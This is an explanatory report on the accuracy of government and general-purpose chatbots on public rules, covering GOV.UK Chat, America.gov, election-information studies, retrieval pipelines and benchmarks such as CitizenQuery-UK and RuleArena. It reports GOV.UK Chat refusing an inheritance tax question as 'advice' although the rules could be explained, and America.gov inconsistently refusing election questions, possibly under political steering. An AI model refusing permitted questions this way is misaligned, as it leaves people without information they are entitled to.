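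LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back their winter fuel payment. The chatbot began its answer with a confident no, which is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the government takes back the payment from people whose total taxable income is over £35,000, so a pensioner who also earned £2,500 from part-time work would have to repay it. The chatbot went on to suggest checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG worries that people will read only the first line.

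This resembles the question about tax-free childcare and an income of £99,000, where the reported answer didn't warn the person that they were just below a limit. Both people mentioned a figure close to a threshold, which strongly suggests they needed to know about the threshold. A good adviser would ask about their other income before answering.

The consumer organization Which? tested the chatbot with questions that its readers commonly ask. When its reporter asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot replied that it could not give advice. Rewording the question didn't help. A chatbot can reasonably decline to recommend what someone should do with their estate, but this one could still have explained the rules on exemptions.

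A refusal like this may not lower the 88 percent answer rate. The chatbot's software separates requests for advice from questions that official guidance can answer. If it classes the inheritance tax question as a request for advice, the refusal counts as the chatbot working properly, although the person still gets no answer.

The chatbot did better on tax for rental income. It explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the correct limits and deadline for reporting the rest. But it didn't mention that landlords must choose between this £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with £12,000 of rent and £4,000 of allowable expenses, for example, can deduct the expenses and pay tax on £8,000. If they also deducted the allowance, they would wrongly declare only £7,000. The chatbot also didn't mention that landlords can't simply deduct mortgage interest as an expense.

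The chatbot also failed to warn about Making Tax Digital, a new system for reporting income that already applied to landlords earning over £50,000. When Which? asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the chatbot gave a detailed answer with the right thresholds and dates. It could find the information on the official pages but didn't mention it to a landlord who hadn't asked, and landlords who have never heard of the system won't know to ask.

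Which? gives one more example. The chatbot replies that someone who earns £12,570 a year does not start paying tax. This is true, because tax starts on the first penny above that amount, but it could confuse someone trying to find out where tax begins.

In its official warning to users, *About GOV.UK Chat* concentrates on hallucinations, in which AI tools "confidently provide false information or facts", and explains that the chatbot uses only government guidance to reduce the risk. The answer about the sister's house fits that description of a hallucination, but the problem with the answers about the pension and the rental income is what they leave out or put last.

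### Why the experts and the 90 percent can both be right

LITRG concluded that the chatbot's accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90 percent, but noted that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The finding doesn't contradict the official figure, and most of the gap could come from differences in the questions asked.

Suppose 80 percent of the public's questions are straightforward, and a chatbot gets 95 percent of those right. The other 20 percent depend on the person's circumstances, and it gets only 70 percent of those right. Its overall accuracy is then 90 percent, but a tax specialist who asks only about rules with awkward conditions will find that three in ten answers are wrong. Specialists have good reason to ask about these rules, since they know where taxpayers go wrong, but their results don't show how well the chatbot answers questions about passport renewals.

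Chance matters too when the sample is small. If each answer is 90 percent likely to be accurate, someone who asks ten questions has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer and a 26 percent chance of getting two or more. Nearly anyone who tests the chatbot for an afternoon will find a mistake, and people want to read about the mistakes.

The testers may also have applied different standards. The answer about the £33,000 pension eventually mentioned the threshold and linked to the right page, so an assessor checking it against a list of facts might well accept it. LITRG objected because it judged that the first line could mislead a hurried reader. I think LITRG's standard is better, since an answer is meant to leave the reader with a correct belief. However, that standard is harder to apply consistently to a thousand answers.

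The 90 percent figure is probably fair for the service as a whole, but it is not much use to someone who is about to give a house to their sister. They need to know how accurate the chatbot is on capital gains tax, and ideally on questions where a mistake costs thousands of pounds. An overall average counts that mistake the same as a wrong answer about a trivial fee. The Government Digital Service could help a lot by publishing accuracy by topic, perhaps starting with tax, which is among the topics people have asked about most since the chatbot's release.

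Outsiders would also benefit from seeing the test questions. *DSIT* stated in October 2025 that the evaluation datasets were not public. The Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes the software that compares expected answers with actual ones, but without the questions, nobody outside the team can tell how many involve thresholds and exceptions. There is a case for keeping some questions secret, since developers could otherwise tune a chatbot to a known test, but publishing only a sample would avoid most of that problem.

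The figures can't show which government had the better chatbot. The British figure of 90 percent falls within the auditors' range for New York, 84.8 to 92.7 percent, but New York's figures relied on the technology office's own labels, which the auditors doubted. The office's report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found some by asking the same question twice. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement", whereas the British assessors mark an answer as inaccurate if it falls short of any of their standards.

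The errors that outsiders found suggest that GOV.UK Chat is considerably better than New York's chatbot. New York's chatbot denied the existence of well-known laws, and all ten staff members who asked it about vouchers got the wrong answer. LITRG and Which? mostly had to look at conditions and edge cases to find errors in GOV.UK Chat, though its error about the sister's house is the clearest exception. This evidence is weak because nobody asked the two chatbots comparable questions and the best-known tests were two years apart. Language models improved between those tests, so New York's design may not have been much worse for its time.

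### America.gov

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to Oberoi (2026) in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. It uses two language models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's company. President Trump presented the site as a replacement for searching tens of thousands of government websites, but at launch it was not connected to the agencies' services, as Legum (2026) pointed out in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*.

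The first tests of the chatbot were about politics. On launch day it contradicted Trump by answering that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. By the next morning it was refusing to answer some people's questions about the election while still telling others that Biden had won. Later that day it was again answering a reporter it had earlier refused, according to Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*.

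Experts offered Lotz several explanations. The question might be on the borderline of what the models treat as political, so the response could vary by chance. The two models might handle it differently, or some people might have received stored answers, which the site can reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI, said the restrictions might also be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants. The models' instructions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

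If answers about institutional rules were as inconsistent as those about the election result, two people asking about a passport fee on the same morning could get different answers. A tester would need to ask each question several times, on different days and from different places.

Health was the other early subject. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026) that she asked 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other topics and got both right and wrong answers. A chatbot could do well on whether a vaccine works and badly on whether Medicare pays for it, or the reverse. TechRadar's more general trial, *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, found the site useful but did not systematically test its answers about rules.

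No one appears to have published a test yet of how accurately America.gov explains the rules on benefits, taxes or passports, which are the questions it is meant to answer. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June 2026 that incorrect answers from the federal tax authority's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. That is some reason for concern, but the IRS chatbots are different systems, so their errors can't be used to estimate America.gov's error rate.

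It would be best to have such a test soon, because in early 2027 the government plans to let people use America.gov to complete forms, applications and renewals, including enrolling in Medicare. At the moment, someone who gets a wrong answer about eligibility has to go to the agency to apply, and may notice the mistake while doing so. Once the site also handles applications, they may have fewer chances to catch it.

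## How general-purpose assistants do on public rules

Someone who gets no answer from an official chatbot can put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Whether this helps depends on how often these assistants misstate public rules. Studies published in 2026 report failure rates from 0 to 90 percent. The rates vary partly because some assistants are better than others, and partly because the researchers asked different questions and defined failure differently.

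### CitizenQuery-UK

The Open Data Institute and its collaborators released the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark in February 2026. It contains 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on 16 subjects, from benefits to driving. To build it, Majithia and colleagues collected the text of 2,781 gov.uk pages and gave it to a language model, Qwen 2.5. For each pair, the model generated a fictional person with an age, income and region, a question that person might ask, and an answer based only on the page. The researchers based the style of the questions on posts from forums such as Reddit, because models tend to write stiffer questions than people do.

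They then tested 11 models on 7,355 of the questions, except for the four ChatGPT models, which they tested on a sample of 500. The models answered from their training, without searching the web.

The scoring has three steps. A small classifier first sets aside replies that decline to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, then splits each remaining reply into single claims. Finally, the same Llama model acts as a judge and marks each claim as supported if the expected answer backs it up. If the expected answer contains K facts, and the judge finds support for S of the N claims in the reply, the measures are:

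$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{N} \qquad \text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right)$$

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \Delta K = N - K$$

F1@K, the main score, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. ΔK measures verbosity. A reply with a ΔK of +5 makes five more claims than the expected answer.

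Suppose the expected answer to the question about withdrawing from a course contains four facts: the general deadline is week 6, the laboratory deadline is week 3, a later withdrawal counts as a fail, and students apply online. A model's reply leaves out only the laboratory deadline and adds three claims: that withdrawing can affect financial aid, that it can delay graduation, and that an adviser can help. The judge finds support for three of the reply's six claims, so precision is 0.5. The reply includes three of the four expected facts, so recall is 0.75. F1@K is 0.6, and ΔK is +2.

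A reply that included the laboratory deadline but left out the online form would also score 0.6, although it would save the chemistry student from a fail. The three extra claims may also be true, since the judge marks them as unsupported only because the expected answer doesn't contain them. F1@K therefore measures how closely a reply matches the expected answer. A score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87 percent of answers are right, so it can't be compared with the 90 percent accuracy that the British government reports for GOV.UK Chat.

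These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Declined | Average ΔK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | +5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | +14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | +5.7 |

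Kimi K2 was the only one of the 11 models to decline more than 1 percent of the questions. The other models' low rates may still be overestimates, because the classifier wrongly flags about one valid answer in 150.

The Open Data Institute gives examples of the models' errors. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

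### Problems with the scores

A model wrote the expected answers, and the researchers assume that each one represents the official text perfectly. Three people checked 100 of the pairs, fewer than one in 200. One of the three pairs printed in the paper is about an employer who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund. According to the expected answer, the money usually comes within three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" for someone who gives their bank details, which makes ten days sound longer than three weeks. A model that explained the timing properly might lose points.

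The questions are also easier than many real ones. The researchers told Qwen to ask only for definite information, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model notices that it needs to know more. The Open Data Institute still found one such failure, in which Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard deadline for a Self Assessment tax return without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines what return it must file and when.

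The benchmark also has nine pairs for every page, so subjects with many gov.uk pages count for more, even if few people ask about them.

Using a small model as the judge may be a bigger problem. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models tested, and its mean score was higher than any ChatGPT model's. It would be surprising if its answers about British rules were better than ChatGPT 5.2's. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that its scoring may have favored its own replies.

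The high scores for such long replies are also hard to explain. Claude 4.5 Haiku's replies make about 17 more claims than the expected answers, and extra claims should lower precision. If each fact could support only one claim, such a reply could score 0.87 only if the expected answer had about 57 facts. But expected answers average about 500 characters, enough for perhaps a dozen facts. If the expected answer had a dozen, the judge must have accepted around 22 of the reply's 29 claims.

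Repetition could be part of the explanation. The formula for recall counts supported claims without checking how many different facts they cover. If the expected answer has four facts, a reply that stated the week 6 deadline in four different ways and never mentioned laboratories would have four supported claims and get a perfect score. Majithia and colleagues adopted F1@K partly to stop models from raising their scores by repeating one correct fact, but the formula in the paper doesn't prevent this.

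They noticed repetition in Haiku's longest replies, but human reviewers rarely found overlapping claims after Llama had split up the text. That suggests the judge was also too lenient, perhaps accepting claims that sounded plausible but weren't in the expected answer. However, the researchers report that the judge agreed well with people on a sample of outputs, so the result remains unexplained.

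ChatGPT 5.2 has the second-highest median score of the 11 models but only the sixth-highest mean, because its scores vary so much. The numbers are consistent with about one reply in seven scoring zero and the others averaging 0.94. A reply scores zero only if the judge finds none of its claims supported. Majithia and colleagues take the wide spread as a sign that the models fail unpredictably, which makes them hard to trust. But a model that is nearly perfect on six questions is unlikely to get everything wrong on the seventh, so some of the low scores may come from bad expected answers or mistakes by the judge.

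The Open Data Institute also reported that when researchers forced the models to be more concise, "their factual accuracy actually dropped". The researchers did this by adding three example answers to the prompt. Scores then fell for six models and rose for five. Of the six models that made fewer claims than before, five scored lower and one, ChatGPT 5.2, scored slightly higher. Most of the changes were small. The mean scores of three ChatGPT models rose by only about 0.01, which could easily be chance in a sample of 500.

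A reply can also score lower because it makes fewer claims, even if the same share of them is correct. Suppose the expected answer has ten facts and the judge finds support for 80 percent of a model's claims. If the model makes 20 claims, 16 have support, so recall reaches its maximum of 1 and F1@K is 0.89. If it makes only 10 claims, 8 have support, so recall and F1@K are both 0.80.

CitizenQuery-UK shows that the models rarely decline to answer and that some of their answers are badly wrong. A parent or a taxpayer can't use it to estimate how likely a wrong answer is.

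### Voting rules in ten US states

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, avoided some of these problems when they tested assistants on US voting rules in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). They worked out the correct answers from official sources before scoring any replies. A language model flagged possible mistakes, but a team of seven analysts made the final decisions on ordinary questions. The assistants could also search the web, as most people's chatbots now can.

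In June 2026, the researchers put 20 questions about each of ten states to six assistants, in English and in Spanish, which gave 2,400 replies. Fifteen of the questions were the kind a voter might ask, such as "Can I vote by mail in Ohio?" The other five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims, such as why a state uses ballot drop boxes despite evidence of abuse. The analysts sorted replies to the ordinary questions into four groups, with a separate label for refusals:

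1. Accurate, specific and clear.
2. Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete. The main answer is correct, but a voter who followed it could still have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away.
3. Outdated. The reply presents an earlier election's dates or a recently changed law as current.
4. Verifiably inaccurate for some other reason. For example, the reply invents a requirement or presents a conditional outcome as automatic.

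The study's main finding is that 29 percent of replies to the ordinary questions in English were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. About 16 percent were incomplete, 6 percent outdated and 6 percent inaccurate. In Spanish, the total was 45 percent.

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that only the outdated and inaccurate replies, 12 percent in English, could meaningfully mislead a voter. That seems too low, because their definition of an incomplete reply includes one that could get a ballot rejected. Some incomplete replies didn't mention that a voter without the right identification can cast a provisional ballot, so a voter who relied on them might go home without voting. Others left out details that were helpful but not essential. The share of replies that could lead someone to lose their vote is therefore probably between 12 and 29 percent.

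The assistants varied a lot:

| Assistant | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | more than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 |

Each English figure rests on 150 replies, so the five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could easily be chance, but their lead over the other four is too large for that. The researchers had to question Muse Spark by hand through its public website, so its result is less comparable with the others. Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3.

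Most of the extra failures in Spanish were omissions. The replies were about as long as the English ones but more often left out an exception or a step. When asked whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the assistants gave an accurate and complete answer 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent of the time in Spanish.

The wording of a question also affected answers within a single language. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without the number by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about the number, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. GOV.UK Chat similarly left Making Tax Digital out of an answer to a landlord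 but explained it well when asked about it.

For each of the four questions with the most errors, at least 7 of 12 replies were outdated or inaccurate, often because a rule had recently changed. Minnesota, for instance, no longer requires the witness for an absentee ballot to be a registered voter in the state or a notary, but the assistants often gave the old requirement.

Arizona gives voters time after an election to confirm a signature that officials couldn't match. Every assistant except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days, but in 2026 the limit was five calendar days. Counted from Election Day, the deadline was Sunday, November 8, rather than Tuesday, November 10. A voter who relied on the old limit and went to the election office on Monday would have been too late.

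In Arizona, no assistant gave accurate and complete answers more than 70 percent of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio, the best assistant gave such answers 83 percent of the time and the worst only 30 percent. The information was evidently available there, and some assistants used it much better than others, so switching to a better assistant would help a voter more in Ohio than in Arizona.

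The assistants did much better on the leading questions, rejecting the false claim in 91 percent of English replies and 89 percent of Spanish ones. Journalists and fact-checkers have written much more about old claims of election fraud than about how to correct a signature in Arizona.

The 29 percent isn't an estimate for the whole country. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, and they asked each assistant each question only once in each language. They reached five of the six assistants through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps.

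### Why other election studies got such different figures

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports the lowest error rate. In September and October 2025, the organization asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries about six states, including how to register to vote and when the elections were. Factual errors appeared in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 percent of Google's. Early in 2026, the organization collected 402 responses and found no factual errors.

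The assistants probably improved, but the second test covered only three of the six states and used a wider set of questions. One new question was where to find the nearest polling place, and the assistants usually answered it by sending people to the state's website.

Google also changed its format during the second test, and from early February it often replaced its written summary with a bare list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which can't give a wrong deadline. Some people want chatbots to point to rules without stating them, which is roughly what these lists did, but States United thought they served voters badly. The number of links rose from about four to ten per response, and the official site wasn't marked.

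The zero also excludes omissions. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 89 percent of the time. These answers still counted as accurate because everyone listed was a real candidate. Many of the gaps were in Arizona, where candidates were still entering the race.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reported far more errors in August 2026. Its researchers posed as people who sympathized with election conspiracy theories and kept challenging the chatbots' replies. The chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, but a third of the replies had a factual error, and a third had a broken link or misleading citation. Half had at least one of these faults, so about one in six had both. Hendrix (2026) discusses the results with Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead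 of the 2026 US Midterms*.

Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He also pointed out that the study didn't examine practical questions about how or where to vote. Its error rate therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot gets a registration deadline wrong.

The highest figure comes from Forum AI, which tested four chatbots on news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent had a factual error, so most of the failures did not involve one.

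Evaluations can rate the same answer differently even when each applies its own definition correctly. Suppose someone asks how to register to vote in Michigan, and an assistant correctly explains how to do it by mail but omits the deadline and links to a page that no longer exists. This answer is accurate by States United's definition. De la Fuente and colleagues would probably call it incomplete. The Brennan Center would count the broken link as a fault but find no factual error. The missing deadline would lower the answer's F1@K score, but the broken link would not affect it.

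The failure rate that de la Fuente and colleagues report in English depends heavily on what counts as a failure. It is 6 percent if only verifiably inaccurate replies count, 12 percent if outdated replies also count, and 29 percent if incomplete replies are included as well.

The results also depend on which assistants are tested. States United tested only products from OpenAI and Google, whose models did best in the ten-state study, falling short in 11 and 16 percent of English replies. The average of 29 percent gives DeepSeek as much weight as ChatGPT, but 44 percent of American adults report using ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot in the survey that States United cites. An average weighted by use would probably be well below 29 percent in English.

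A larger study from October 2026 found similar differences between products. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, which analyzed 151,872 answers from seven AI products (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by NPR, 13.9 percent of the answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

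Questions about candidates can push error rates up further. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, chatbots answered 34 percent of researchers' questions incorrectly, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*. They mixed up candidates and got identification rules wrong. An error rate for election questions depends heavily on the mix of questions about candidates and questions about where to vote.

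Results also go out of date quickly. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that four of five chatbots got Nevada's registration rules wrong in 2024, but all of today's assistants are newer than those tested. Even the ten-state study, from June 2026, may no longer describe ChatGPT well, because OpenAI planned to start using voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works that autumn, according to Anchor Change's *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check*.

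The rules also change. Arizona's limit of five calendar days is temporary and covers elections only through 2026. Unless lawmakers extend it, the old limit of five business days could return for the 2028 election, which would make the answer that nearly every assistant gave correct again.

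## How retrieval from a rulebook works, and where it fails

Most of the assistants that misstated Arizona's deadline could search the web, where old versions of a rule can remain long after it changes. An institution can avoid some of these errors by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to have its chatbot answer only from its current rulebook. Even then, the software may fail to find the whole rule, or the model may misapply a rule it has.

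Suppose a city sells parking permits to residents and runs a chatbot built like GOV.UK Chat. Its refund rule is spread over three places:

- On the page about resident permits, under "Refunds": "If you cancel your permit, we will refund the full months left on it."
- Further down that page, under "Short-stay permits": "These permits are non-refundable."
- On a separate page of definitions: "A short-stay permit lasts six months or less."

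A resident with a six-month permit is moving away in three weeks and asks the chatbot, "Can I get money back if I cancel my parking permit?" The correct answer is no. If the chatbot answers yes, the resident may cancel today, lose three weeks of parking and get no refund.

### Preparing the pages

Most of the work of retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GOV.UK Chat can search only about 100,000, according to *DSIT*, the official record from October 2025. A filter removes whole types of document likely to contain personal data, and the developers use page labels to favor authoritative, up-to-date pages.

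Later steps cannot recover a page that the filter removed. If the city's definitions were in an excluded type of document, the chatbot could still find that short-stay permits are non-refundable, but not that a six-month permit is a short-stay permit. GOV.UK Chat also uses only guidance, while Acts and regulations are on a separate official website. If a guide leaves out an exception for simplicity, the chatbot cannot find it elsewhere.

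Filtering is also the first defense against outdated rules. Whenever an editor publishes a change, the publishing system sends the new version to the chatbot's search index, as the Government Digital Service's *Message Queue consumption* explains. This keeps edited pages current in the index, but it doesn't remove an old news item announcing that "all parking permits are now refundable", which may still be online because nobody thought to withdraw it.

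Next, the software splits the pages into passages called chunks. The first version of GOV.UK Chat worked with whole pages, but the Government Digital Service found that some were too long for the model to answer from. A chunk now usually covers one heading and the text under it, according to the Government Digital Service's software documentation, *govuk-chat*. The 100,000 pages yield about 700,000 chunks.

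Splitting by headings has clear advantages over cutting the text every few hundred words, which can separate a sentence from its condition. The Government Digital Service decided against a Google search service partly because the team could adjust the service's automatic splitting only by size (*Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval*, 2025). GOV.UK Chat also gives the model a description of the page and the headings above each chunk. For example, the headings "Resident parking permits" and "Short-stay permits" would show which permits the sentence "These permits are non-refundable" refers to.

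But drafters often give an exception its own heading. The city's refund rule and its exception are then separate items in the index, and the search may return one without the other.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. GOV.UK Chat uses Amazon's Titan model for this. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector too, and the software looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a chunk's vector *c*:

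$$\text{similarity}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The question "Can I get money back?" can therefore match a passage about refunds even if the two share no words.

### From the question to the passages

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* describes how a language model sorts each message before the chatbot answers, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. The resident's question is easy to sort. But if they had asked "Should I cancel my permit before I move?", the chatbot might have declined to give advice, as it did with the question about inheritance tax, and not stated the refund rule.

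Earlier messages also affect the result. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users that the chatbot interprets new questions in light of previous ones, and that clearing the chat before changing the subject makes answers more accurate. If the resident had just asked about business permits, the chatbot might take the question about refunds to be about those permits.

The search comes next. Suppose it gives the city's passages these scores:

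| Passage | Similarity to the question |
| --- | --- |
| Resident permits: refunds | 0.82 |
| Business permits: refunds | 0.78 |
| Visitor vouchers: refunds | 0.74 |
| Resident permits: short-stay permits | 0.69 |
| Definitions | 0.41 |

If the software forwards only the top three passages, it leaves out the exception. Two of those passages are similar rules from the wrong documents, and they rank above the exception because they mention refunds and cancellation throughout.

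This is a general weakness of searching by similarity. The search compares each passage with the question, but an exception matters because of its connection to the rule. The definition that decides the case is the hardest to find because it doesn't mention money, refunds or cancellation. Passing on four passages instead of three would catch the exception, but in a real index dozens of passages could rank between the exception and the definition.

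GOV.UK Chat then adjusts the ranking using a weight for each type of document. Its developers reviewed every type on GOV.UK and set the weights so that current guidance ranks above less useful material. For the city, this would probably push down the old news item about refunds. But each weight applies to every document of that type, so if the exception appeared only in a formal parking order, and the city weighted orders below guides, the exception would drop even further.

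### From the passages to the answer

The model then writes an answer from the passages. GOV.UK Chat's developers instruct it to use only GOV.UK guidance, cite the pages it uses and work through its reasoning before answering. If the model receives the refund passage without the exception, it will probably reply that the resident can cancel and get back the full months left on the permit. The passage fully supports this answer. The instruction to use only the guidance also stops the model from adding a general warning that short permits often have different terms, because no passage supports one.

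Suppose the refund passage ended with "subject to section 9 of the Parking Order". A person reading the page could click on the link to section 9. The model would receive the reference but not section 9 itself, because a similarity search doesn't follow references.

Even if the search returns the exception, the missing definition can cause an error. In ordinary language, a short stay might be a weekend, so the model could reasonably tell someone with a six-month permit that the exception doesn't apply to them.

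Finally, another call to a language model checks the answer. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* says this check looks for personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things, and *DSIT* adds tone and quality. The wrong answer about the refund would pass, because it is polite, legal and clearly written. A check for missing exceptions would need the exceptions themselves, which the search failed to find.

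More checking also has drawbacks. When designing this step, the team considered a separate call for each kind of problem, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the team chose a single call and planned to watch for false positives, in which the check blocks a good answer.

A wrong answer often doesn't reveal which step failed. When GOV.UK Chat reportedly told someone earning £99,000 that no upper income limit affected their tax-free childcare, the passage about the £100,000 limit may never have reached the model, or the model may have received it and misused it. Better search would fix only the first problem.

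### How much of the problem is the search?

One way to separate the two is to run a test twice, once with a search and once with the right documents supplied. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) did this for an invented bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. The chatbots had to help a simulated customer, for example by replacing a lost card or disputing a payment, and passed only if the bank's database was correct at the end. The average task required information from about 19 documents.

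These are the success rates for the strongest version of each developer's models:

| Model | Best result with search | Right documents supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |

Using one common embedding model, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved only 57 percent of the documents it needed. Even when given every necessary document, it failed six tasks in ten.

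Some of those failures come from misapplying rules. For instance, the bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit if the customer has a dispute pending. When customers asked to file a dispute and raise their limit, many chatbots handled the requests in the order given, so the dispute blocked the increase. Others accepted a customer's word that a dispute had succeeded, although the bank's system showed it was still under review.

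The rates are for whole tasks, so they don't show how often a chatbot gets a question about rules wrong. A task requires about 9.5 actions on average, and one mistake is enough to fail it. If a chatbot got each action right 91 percent of the time, and the mistakes were independent, it would finish about 40 percent of the tasks. Answering a question about a parking refund takes fewer steps. The models are also about a year old, though *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) still listed the best published results as about 25 percent with search and 40 percent with the documents.

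Shi and colleagues tested skipping the search and giving the model all 698 documents at once. Among the models that could take in that much text, the best success rate was about 12 percent, well below the results with search. This suggests that irrelevant documents can do a lot of harm.

### RuleArena

In *RuleArena*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) removed the search step by giving models the relevant rulebook, along with 816 problems about American Airlines' baggage fees, US income tax and player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA). In the baggage problems, a model has to work out what a passenger owes for the ticket and all the bags. In the tax problems, it has to work out the final bill or refund from a description of the taxpayer. The researchers wrote programs to calculate the correct answers to the baggage and tax problems, and made these problems harder by adding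 bags or tax forms.

In the 2024 tests without a worked example, OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the six models, solved 54 percent of the easiest baggage problems and 21 percent of the hardest. GPT-4o solved 2 percent of the easiest and none of the hardest.

The models' mistakes involved the same features of rules that cause trouble in a search. Models often skipped rules that apply only under certain conditions. For example, American charged $200 for a bag weighing 98 pounds and $30 for one measuring 64 inches. If a bag was both too heavy and too large, only the higher fee applied, but models often added the two to get $230, even though the text they had received included the rule about the higher fee. Models also confused similar rules, such as two NBA salary exceptions that apply to teams on different sides of the salary cap. Adding irrelevant rules made the results significantly worse.

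Small errors accumulate here too. On the hardest tax problems, o1-preview used about 98 percent of the rules it needed and applied 91 percent of them correctly, but got only 19 percent of the final answers right.

Newer models do much better. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) tested three of them on the 300 tax problems in November and found a mistake in the benchmark. On one line of the tax form, taxpayers must subtract one number from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answer key didn't change negative results to zero. In one problem, it carried forward −$1,090 and gave a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this mistake changed 27 of the 300 answers.

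| Model | Year of test | Right by the original key | Right by the corrected key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 16% | – |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 40% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 65% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT6 Luna | 2026 | 80% | 87% |

The 2024 figures combine the three levels of difficulty and come from the tests without a worked example. Haiku and Gemma are among their developers' smaller models, so the best available models may well score higher. But even with all the rules supplied, GPT6 Luna got about one return in eight wrong, and better retrieval can't fix those errors.

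Institutions that test their own chatbots could make a similar mistake in their answer keys. The researchers' program omitted a condition that changes the result, so for two years the benchmark marked answers wrong when they followed the tax form.

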